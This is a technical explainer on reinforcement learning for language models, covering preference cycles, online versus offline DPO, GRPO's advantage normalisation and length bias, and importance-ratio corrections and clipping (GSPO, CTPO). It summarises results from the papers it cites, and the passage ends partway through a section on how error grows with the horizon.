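Suppose a person prefers F to G for its accuracy and tone, G to H for its accuracy and brevity, and H to F for its brevity and tone. A reward that matched these preferences would have to satisfy R(F) > R(G) > R(H) > R(F), which is impossible. Fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison, although the person's choices are perfectly predictable. RLHF then leaves the policy unchanged. If the reference model writes F 80% of the time and G and H 10% each, so will the trained policy, even though the person would prefer H to the policy's response 85% of the time.

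Groups can produce such cycles too, even if each member has a consistent ranking. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work arguing that differences between raters often cause these cycles, and they consider the Bradley–Terry assumption unreasonable for pooled judgements.

Other methods work directly with the preference probabilities. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists two well-known examples, IPO by Azar and colleagues and Nash-MD by Munos and colleagues. IPO aims for a high win rate against a fixed policy while staying close to the reference. If the fixed policy is the reference model above and the penalty for moving away from the reference is weak, IPO would move towards H. But H always loses to G, so a policy can do well against a fixed opponent and badly against a different one.

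Nash-MD treats training as a game between two policies, which a policy wins by writing the response that people prefer. Without a penalty, the solution is what the dueling-bandit literature calls a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. For the cycle of F, G and H, it writes each response with probability one third, so users with the same question get different answers by chance. If there are no cycles and one response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner writes that response. The practical value of these methods therefore depends partly on how common cycles are.

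### Why online training still does better

DPO is offline, since it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, the policy generates new responses throughout training and learns from feedback on them. The feedback can come from new human judgements, which add information but are slow and expensive to collect, or from a reward model trained on the original comparisons.

Offline training depends heavily on which responses the data cover. Suppose the two-token data contain only comparisons of AA with AB. Both start with A, so the probability of the first token cancels from the DPO loss, and the loss is the same whether the policy starts with A half the time or once in a thousand attempts. In the second case, an online method would sample mostly BA and BB, and could score them or apply the KL penalty. Bose and colleagues therefore propose combining offline data with new comparisons,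 and prove that in certain simplified MDPs this needs fewer samples than either source alone.

It is harder to explain why online training helps when the labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Such a model can't contain any information about people's preferences that was missing from its data and starting network. Swamy and colleagues prove that if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, and optimisation is exact, two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same solutions. (With a reference model, they also assume that the policy network can represent the best solutions.)

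*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* then tested this on Reddit summaries, with the same loss and settings for both kinds of training. For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO. The paper reports how often GPT-4o chose each model's summaries over human-written ones, averaged over three runs.

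| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training from the SFT model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same number of updates and no extra human data.

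Several common explanations fit the results poorly. Every run used the same form of regularisation, so a better KL penalty can't be the whole reason. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the online results by only about half a point, which counts against the idea that extra samples make a good policy easier to find even though they add no information. When all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own summaries, a round of online training still raised the offline DPO model from 56.8% to 65.2%, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on reward models benefiting more from varied data.

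The surviving explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to recognise good finished text. DPO's implied reward is an action value, so the network has to learn, for every prefix, how well the response can still turn out. In theory a formula converts the reward into the action value, but for long responses this means solving an RL problem. Online training learns the reward from the scarce human data and uses generated samples for the conversion. Two results support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implied rewards did, at both model sizes.

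*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares RLHF and DPO theoretically, assuming linear reward models and a matching class of simple policies. RLHF's error depends on the number of reward parameters and DPO's on the number of policy parameters, so RLHF has the advantage when rewards are simpler than policies and data are limited. DPO can do better when the reward model is too simple to express what people want, because more data can't remove the error this causes in RLHF.

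Swamy and colleagues also ran two tests meant to remove the advantage of online training. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which left little to plan after the first word. Online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, which is as hard to predict as the reference is to write. Online training scored 0.352, no better than the 0.354 for offline DPO, while a second offline pass reached 0.358.

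Both results match the prediction, but both could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement of any kind, and a reward model that can't predict the hidden reference would give poor labels whatever causes the usual gap. The explanation also predicts that the gap vanishes with unlimited data. When Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset size, they found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points, so either their data were far from that limit or the explanation is incomplete. They expect online training to have a larger advantage in conversations and tool use, where a policy has to plan further ahead, but their experiments did not test this.

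## Giving every token the same credit

Giving each token its own credit requires a critic or many extra samples, and both take a lot of compute. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs neither. It compares each response with other responses to the same prompt, then gives every token in a response the same credit. Methods without a critic now dominate research on RL for language models, according to Yang and colleagues.

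### How GRPO works

For each prompt, the training software samples a group of G responses and scores them. It subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem, and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58, so the two correct answers have the same total weight as the six wrong ones.

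Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage, so even a false start in a correct solution gets +1.73.

The software averages over the tokens in each response, and then over the responses:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

Here ρ is the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved more than ε from 1 in the rewarded direction. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so without the penalty the gradient is

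$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Apart from a constant factor, this differs from the leave-one-out update only in that it divides by the standard deviation and by the response's length L, and both divisions change what the model learns.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

When answers are simply right or wrong, the advantages depend only on the success rate p. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes them as

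$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

GRPO can be read as a contrastive loss that raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with weights that depend on the model's success rate. When the model succeeds 25% of the time, a correct answer counts three times as much as a wrong one. At 90%, a wrong answer counts nine times as much as a correct one (weights of 3.0 and 0.33), so GRPO strongly penalizes each remaining mistake.

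Subtracting the average is enough to produce these proportions. Dividing by the standard deviation only multiplies the weight of the whole prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.0 for a prompt with one correct answer in eight and 2.0 for one with four in eight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts that are very hard or very easy. For large groups, and leaving out the division by length, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. This isn't necessarily a fault. Some researchers choose to maximise log p because it favours hard prompts even more strongly.

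The division also weakens the KL penalty. Without it, penalised training multiplies the reference model's odds of success by e^(1/β). In Mroueh's analysis, each round of GRPO sets the odds to the reference odds times e^(1/(βσ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the previous policy. With β = 1 and a reference model that succeeds 25% of the time, training without the division would raise the success rate to 48%. GRPO would raise it to 77% after one round and eventually to about 81%.

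Mroueh proves that if this process settles at some success rate, that rate is higher than the reference model's. The main proof leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the exact optimum. In a small test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. It barely changed on problems that the model never solved at the start.

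### "RL in Name Only?"

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that this procedure is hardly reinforcement learning. They object that the state is only a record of the model's past actions, and that GRPO spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens regardless of how promising each partial response was. In their view, these two assumptions reduce the token-level MDP to a contextual bandit, in which the tokens together form one large action.

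They then simplify the GRPO objective. They drop the KL penalty and assume that the ratios stay within the clipping range. All correct answers to a prompt share the advantage A⁺ and all wrong ones share A⁻, so at the first update the gradient splits into two sums:

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[A^+\sum_{\text{correct}}\frac{1}{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) + A^-\sum_{\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right]$$

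The sum over correct answers is a supervised fine-tuning gradient on text the model wrote itself, and the sum over wrong answers is the same kind of gradient with its sign reversed. The procedure samples answers, checks them, updates the model and repeats. Samineni and colleagues call it filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

To test the equivalence, they replaced GRPO's advantages with +0.5 for every correct answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. They kept the importance ratios and clipping, and discarded groups whose five answers were all correct or all wrong. They also trained on correct answers alone and on wrong answers alone. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for two Qwen-2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

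| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 78.24 | 37.73 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.19 | 76.87 | 42.43 | 70.82 |
| Fine-tuning, correct and wrong answers | 55.72 | 76.37 | 37.86 | 65.89 |
| Fine-tuning, correct answers only | 51.71 | 74.98 | 44.01 | 53.57 |
| Fine-tuning, wrong answers only | 55.27 | 76.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

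On GSM8K, GRPO and fine-tuning on both kinds of answer scored almost the same. Their scores were also close on larger models. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with fine-tuning, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct reached 82.4% with GRPO, 81.9% with PPO and 83.7% with fine-tuning.

The Countdown results support the claim less well. The fine-tuning variant has no KL penalty, so the fair comparison is with GRPO without the penalty, which led by 4.6 points with the smaller model and 4.9 with the larger. With about 1,000 test problems, the standard error of each difference is about 2 points, so random variation in the choice of problems probably doesn't explain both gaps. Fine-tuning led by an even larger margin with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K. On the harder MATH-500, that model scored 49.4% after fine-tuning and 34.0% after GRPO, compared with 40.8%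 before training.

### How far the argument goes

The algebra is correct, but it applies to almost any policy gradient method. REINFORCE also multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own actions by a weight, whatever the task, and methods differ in how they choose the weights.

The fine-tuning variant is a policy gradient method. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, its weights of +0.5 and −0.5 are the reward minus a constant baseline of 0.5. Training on correct answers alone corresponds to a baseline of 0, and training on wrong answers alone to a baseline of 1. A constant baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so without the division by length, the clipping and the discarded groups, all three variants would push the model in the same direction on average, with different amounts of noise.

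The discarded groups may explain why training on wrong answers alone failed on Countdown. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all five answers are wrong in 95% of groups. Discarding these groups has no effect when training uses only correct answers, because they contain none. When training uses only wrong answers, discarding the groups removes about 96% of the average gradient and leaves mostly noise.

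Lowering the probability of wrong answers also differs from ordinary fine-tuning, which has a text to imitate and can stop when the model reproduces it. A wrong answer doesn't indicate what the model should write instead, and its log-probability has no lower bound, so training on a fixed set of wrong answers could keep lowering it indefinitely. Sampling new answers from the model during training limits this, because answers that have become rare stop appearing in the batch.

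A problem also doesn't become a bandit just because its state is made of past actions. The state of a scrambled Rubik's cube can be written as the starting position and the list of turns so far. Each turn has a deterministic result, and the only reward may come when the cube is solved, but it still helps to know which intermediate positions are promising. PPO uses the same states as GRPO but gives different tokens different credit, so the bandit description follows from the uniform credit, which is a design choice in the algorithm.

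PPO's tie with GRPO on GSM8K suggests that finer credit brought little benefit there. The tie is weak evidence about harder tasks, because the answers had at most 1,024 tokens and scores above 90% left little room for one method to do much better than the other. VinePPO's gains with more accurate values, and PPO's advantage in small batches, appeared on harder mathematics and longer tasks.

Some of the improvement may also have come from formatting. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned on mathematics, scored close to zero before training and above 80% after training with each of the three methods. Prompt format alone can cause a score that low. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of MATH-500 problems when they gave it only the question, but none when they wrapped the question in the template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, an earlier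 version of R1 trained without supervised fine-tuning. Any reasonable training method can recover that kind of loss, so such tests don't separate good methods from mediocre ones or show whether training adds new abilities.

### Finer credit from shared openings

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, but comparing the responses in a group can still distinguish good tokens from bad ones. For example, a group of eight responses from the two-token model might contain three AA, one AB, two BA and two BB. Three of the eight succeed, so the average reward is 0.375.

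Before the division by the standard deviation, AB raises the probability of its opening A with a weight of 0.625. Each of the three AA responses lowers the probability of the same token, in the same state, with a weight of 0.375. The net weight on an opening A is −0.5, or −0.125 for each of the four responses that contain it. This per-response weight equals the average reward of the responses that start with A (0.25) minus the group average. An opening B gets +0.125 per response. The true advantages are −0.15 for A and +0.15 for B, so these estimates are fairly good even without a critic.

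*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that GRPO behaves as though it contained a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a response. The implied reward for a shared opening is the average score of all the responses in the group that begin with it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss divided by the total number of tokens in the group. Dividing by each response's own length instead would give copies of the same opening different weights.

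In an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with six responses per prompt, 99.8% of groups contained at least two responses with the same opening, though a few shared words were enough to count. The shared portion grew as training progressed and the model's answers became more alike. Once a response has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens all receive the same credit, and in a long solution the decisive mistake may well come after that point.

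The theorem describes how whole-response updates average out, which is also true of leave-one-out updates, but it doesn't add information to GRPO. VinePPO gets more information from the same principle by deliberately sampling nine endings from every step.

Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the implied rewards. In one of their examples, six responses have an average reward of 0.42. Three of them share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0. Their average of 0.33 is below the group's, so the update makes the opening less likely, even though the best response in the group begins with it. The update also pushes the opening down three times, once for each response that shares it. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's weight by the number of responses that share the opening up to that token.

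Whether this is a flaw is debatable. Under the current policy, the opening does lead to below-average results, just as A does in the two-token model. Counting it three times reflects how often the policy sampled it, as an unbiased gradient requires. But a policy gradient credits an opening according to how the current policy continues it, and a better policy might continue it well. λ-GRPO reduces the penalty on such openings but optimizes a different objective.

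This can help when a good path is surrounded by bad ones. In an artificial task with a tree of left and right moves, the best path earned 1, all other paths with the same first move earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. GRPO found the best path early on, but by the end of training it no longer produced that path in any of five runs. λ-GRPO produced it 75% of the time on average.

The results on real problems are more modest. λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two models, two KL penalty strengths and five tests, though some of the tests have only a few dozen problems. With the Qwen-based model and no penalty, GRPO averaged 48.4% and λ-GRPO averaged 55.8%, but the GRPO run was a poor baseline because the model had averaged 51.8% before this training. With the penalty, the averages were 53.9% and 57.4%, though GRPO did better on MATH-500.

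### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, each token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.0058 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.00058 if it has 1,000, so long wrong answers are penalised less per token. Correct answers get positive weights, which are larger per token when the answer is short, so training favours short correct answers.

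A policy gradient raises the average of whatever number multiplies ∇log π(y | x). Here that number is A/L, the advantage divided by the response length. Wrong answers have a negative advantage, so the model can raise the average by making them longer, even if it gets no more answers right. A discount factor below 1 creates the same incentive when wrong answers earn a negative reward.

Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of each response's length. DAPO, a 2025 variant, still divides by the standard deviation but replaces each response's length with the total number of tokens. The table compares the weights per token under each method, multiplied by 1,000, for a group of eight responses. One correct answer and three wrong ones have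 100 tokens each, and the other four responses have 1,000 each. The constant for Dr. GRPO is 1,000.

| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +17.3 | +3.15 | +0.75 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1.73 | +3.15 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −5.8 | −1.05 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.58 | −1.05 | −0.25 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO treat a token the same way regardless of the length of its response. This matters more than the overall size of the weights, since developers can adjust the learning rate. *λ-GRPO* (2025), which shares only its name with Sullivan and Koller's method, describes DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial remedies that can't adapt to different tasks, and proposes learning the token weights instead.

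PPO implementations can have the same bias as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer with both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. A Llama model showed a similar difference in length. Since Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, these runs don't show the separate effect of no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

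*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the correction to GRPO left performance trends unchanged. Its experiments compared training on correct answers alone with training on wrong answers alone.

Samineni and colleagues observed the length bias in their Countdown runs. When they trained with GRPO or fine-tuned on both correct and wrong answers, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When they fine-tuned on correct answers alone, lengths stayed roughly constant, which fits the explanation that penalties on wrong answers cause the growth. They attribute the growth to uniform credit combined with the division by length, but Dr. GRPO keeps the uniform credit and still reduces the growth, so the division seems to be the main cause.

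DeepSeek had presented the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues both suggest that the length bias explains some of this growth, but Liu and colleagues' measurements indicate that it can't explain all of it. On 500 mathematics problems, the average correct answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, although the bias should have favoured shorter correct answers. R1-Zero also solves harder problems, which need longer solutions, and this may account for part of the growth in correct answers.

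## Correcting for responses sampled from an older policy

Token and whole-response updates agree on average when the responses are sampled from the policy being updated. In practice, they often come from an older version. Generating thousands of tokens one after another is slow, and extra processors do little to speed up a single response, so developers make several updates from each round of sampling. They generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the policy after each one. By the eighth mini-batch, the policy has changed seven times. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating while others update the policy, so one long response can contain tokens from several versions.

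Probabilities can differ even when the parameters are the same. Developers usually generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as Megatron or FSDP. The two programs round and add numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in a token's probability is small but that the largest can reach 1.0, which means that one program assigns the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models make the problem worse. They process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a rounding difference can change which experts they use.

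Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split a token's importance ratio into a factor for each cause:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{engine mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

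Here μ is the probability the inference engine used, π_old is the training software's probability with the same parameters, and π_θ is the current policy. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the numerical differences between engines stay roughly constant during training, while staleness changes with every update. Some mismatches have simple fixes. For example, an engine that samples only from the most probable tokens should report probabilities renormalized over those tokens.

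### The exact correction and the usual one

Importance sampling gives more weight to responses that have become more likely since the old policy wrote them. If ρₜ is the ratio for token t, the exact weight for a response is the product of its token ratios:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L}\rho_j\right) R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

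PPO and GRPO instead weight each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. Leaving out clipping and baselines, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \rho_t\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The two are identical when every ratio is 1, but otherwise they can point in opposite directions. Suppose the only thing training has changed in the two-token example is that the policy now chooses B after A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. Responses that start with A now succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for those that start with B. The true gradient for u, which controls the first token, has risen from −0.075 to +0.025, so training should make A more likely.

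The samples, however, come from the old policy, under which A usually led to failure. The first token's own ratio is 1 because its probability hasn't changed, so the token-level update still averages −0.075. The product of the ratios for AB is 3, and weighting that response by 3 gives the correct average of +0.025. But it also raises the variance of a single-sample estimate from 0.082 to 0.287.

Correcting only for the engine mismatch has a similar limit. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a token's mismatch ratio corrects that token's probability but not how often the engine produces the text before it.

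### The token objective as a first-order approximation

Zheng and colleagues justify the usual update by assuming that the policies are close. Write each ratio as ρₜ = 1 + δₜ, where δₜ is small, and multiply out the product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{L}(1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_{t}\delta_t + \sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j + \dots \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t = \sum_t \rho_t - (L-1)$$

The exact objective is the average of R times the product of the ratios ρₜ. If we write each ratio as ρₜ = 1 + δₜ and drop the terms that multiply two or more δs, the objective becomes the average of R Σρₜ − R(L − 1). The term R(L − 1) doesn't depend on θ, and ∇ρₜ = ρₜ∇log π_θ(yₜ | sₜ), so the gradient of this approximation is the token-level update.

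The two objectives agree to first order, but their gradients are guaranteed to match only when all the ratios are 1. For token t, the exact weight is the product of all the ratios, while the usual weight is ρₜ, so the usual gradient already leaves out the δs of all the other tokens. In the two-token example, the omitted δ for AB is 2, large enough to reverse the sign.

Small changes can also compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, while the first-order approximation is 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11. This is an extreme case because all the ratios are on the same side of 1. If half were 1.01 and half 0.99, the product would be about 0.95.

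The exact product of the token ratios can vary widely for long responses. If the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance of the product is about 0.11 after 1,000 tokens and 22,000 after 100,000. With variance that high, a few responses would dominate the update.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, show that the two updates for one response differ by at most |A|(eᴰ − 1) times the summed sizes of the token gradients, where D is the sum of |log ρₜ|. To reduce D, they apply a random acceptance test to each token and set the ratio of accepted tokens to 1. The accepted tokens follow the current policy, but the rejected ones stay in the update, and the combination is biased. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and their probabilities have changed from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The test always accepts the first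 token, so its weight is 1 instead of the correct 1.6. The method may still help by reducing noise, and the paper reports gains on mathematics and search tasks.

### Experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model

Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter MoE model from the Qwen3 family on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 or 0 and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They deliberately made the mismatch large by running the inference engine at lower numerical precision than the training software. Their method, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with token ratios, the group's average reward as a baseline, and clipping. Every update used 1,024 responses.

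With one update per batch, the responses come from the current policy, so the ratio corrects only for the mismatch between the inference and training engines. MiniRL was stable and scored highest on 90 competition problems. Without the ratio, training quickly collapsed. Dividing by response length lowered the scores, but training stayed stable.

The researchers then sampled batches of 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 responses and made two, four or eight updates per batch. Stable training now required both clipping and Routing Replay, which makes the training software reuse recorded experts instead of choosing them again. One version, R2, reuses the experts that the training software chose with the old parameters, and the other, R3, reuses those that the inference engine chose. R2 did better with two updates per batch and R3 with four or eight, where R2 eventually became unstable. Both keep the ratios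 closer to 1, but they train the model with experts that it might not otherwise choose. R3 does this from the first update, which may explain why it did worse when there was little staleness to correct.

The paper therefore recommends a plain policy gradient with the ratio correction for fresh samples, clipping with R2 for light reuse, and clipping with R3 for heavier reuse. Stable runs reached similar peak scores however much they reused samples. A smaller model also ended at about the same level whichever of three fine-tuning datasets it started from, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on that data and more on RL itself.

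The runs are good evidence that these corrections stabilise training on this kind of model, but weaker evidence for the theory behind them. Dividing by length breaks the first-order approximation, according to the paper's analysis, yet the runs that did this didn't collapse. The experiments also left out whole-response ratios and whole-response clipping, so they can't show that token ratios work better.

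### Clipping tokens or whole responses

PPO and GRPO clip each token's ratio separately. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule as a mask that sets a token's gradient to zero if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 1 − ε. This keeps variance low but adds a second bias, because the update now drops some tokens in addition to ignoring changes elsewhere in the response.

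The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. With ε = 0.2, clipping blocks further increases for a token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.0013, because the ratio is 1.3, even though the probability has changed by only 0.0003. It allows further decreases for a token that has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81. Qi and colleagues propose replacing clipping with a mask based on the divergence between the two policies' distributions.

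*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out another gap. PPO uses the full ratio when the advantage is negative and the ratio is far above 1. That is reasonable when the policy has started to overuse a bad token, but an engine mismatch can also produce a large ratio. A token with probability 0.001 in the inference engine and 0.9 in the training software has a ratio of 900. MiniRL limits the damage by capping ratios at 5.

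Results can depend heavily on the clipping range, ε. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), GRPO's training reward on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended at 0.196, 0.467 and 0.514 for ε = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. On a smaller model, the range made little difference. A comparison between two methods may therefore partly reflect how well researchers tuned the clipping for each.

Alibaba's Qwen team proposed clipping whole responses in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). The method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

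$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L}\rho_t\right)^{1/L}$$

Every token in the response gets the same weight s, and clipping keeps or drops the whole response. Taking the L-th root keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large, but it also removes most of the correction. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, s is 1.01, while the exact weight is about 21,000.

GSPO's benefits may therefore come mainly from clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter MoE model twice with GSPO's clipping, once with s as a weight and once without. The reward curves mostly overlapped, but the paper describes this test as preliminary.

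The case for GSPO rests on measured stability more than on theory. The Qwen team reports that it trained large MoE models stably without complex extra measures. The evidence that GSPO raises scores is mixed. In an experiment with adaptive clipping ranges, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training with whole-response ratios gave a score of 17.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 14.6% for token ratios, but the averages across all the mathematics tests were close, at 37.9% and 37.6%.

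Token ratios aren't readily available for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the whole response as one action and approximates its probability. The raw ratio for the whole response was unusable because it became extremely large or close to zero. Dividing the ratio's logarithm by the response's length, as GSPO does, made training stable. On Sudoku, splitting the same approximation among tokens worked at first, but training then collapsed.

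### Correcting for the text so far

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose a compromise called CTPO. It weights token t by the product of the ratios up to and including that token:

$$\rho_t^{\text{cum}} = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\rho_j$$

The prefix ratio for token t corrects for how likely the current policy is, compared with the old one, to write the text so far and then choose token t. The ratios of later tokens average to 1, so including them would add only noise, provided that the advantage of token t doesn't depend on which later tokens the old policy wrote. The proof that the prefix ratio is unbiased uses exact token advantages, which meet this condition.

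In practice, CTPO follows GRPO and gives every token the advantage of the finished response, which depends on the later tokens. The table shows the effect on the first token in the two-token example, with the reward as the advantage and no clipping.

| Weight on the first token | Average estimate for u (true +0.025) | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ratio (PPO, GRPO) | −0.075 | 0.082 |
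| Prefix ratio (CTPO) | −0.075 | 0.082 |
| Length-normalised response ratio (GSPO) | −0.038 | 0.136 |
| Full product of ratios | +0.025 | 0.287 |

For the first token, the prefix ratio is the token's own ratio, so it doesn't account for the improvement in what follows A. Exact advantages under the current policy would correct the estimate to +0.025. The prefix ratio matters more for later tokens, because the text before them may have become more or less likely.

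Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Across four competitions, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4% with CTPO, 47.7% with GSPO and 43.2% with GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%, respectively.

Much of CTPO's lead seems to come from how it sets its clipping range. The sum of the log-ratios spreads out roughly in proportion to √t, so CTPO widens the range at the same rate. With a fixed range, the larger model scored 55.7%, almost the same as GSPO. There is a theoretical argument for the prefix ratio, but the experiments don't yet show that the ratio itself accounts for the gain.

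### How the error grows with the horizon

Trust-region theory bounds the gap between the true expected reward of the new policy and the value that the token-level objective predicts from old samples. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give the bound

$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; 2\,(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T)^2\, A_{\max} \;\le\; T^2\,\bar\kappa\, A_{\max}$$

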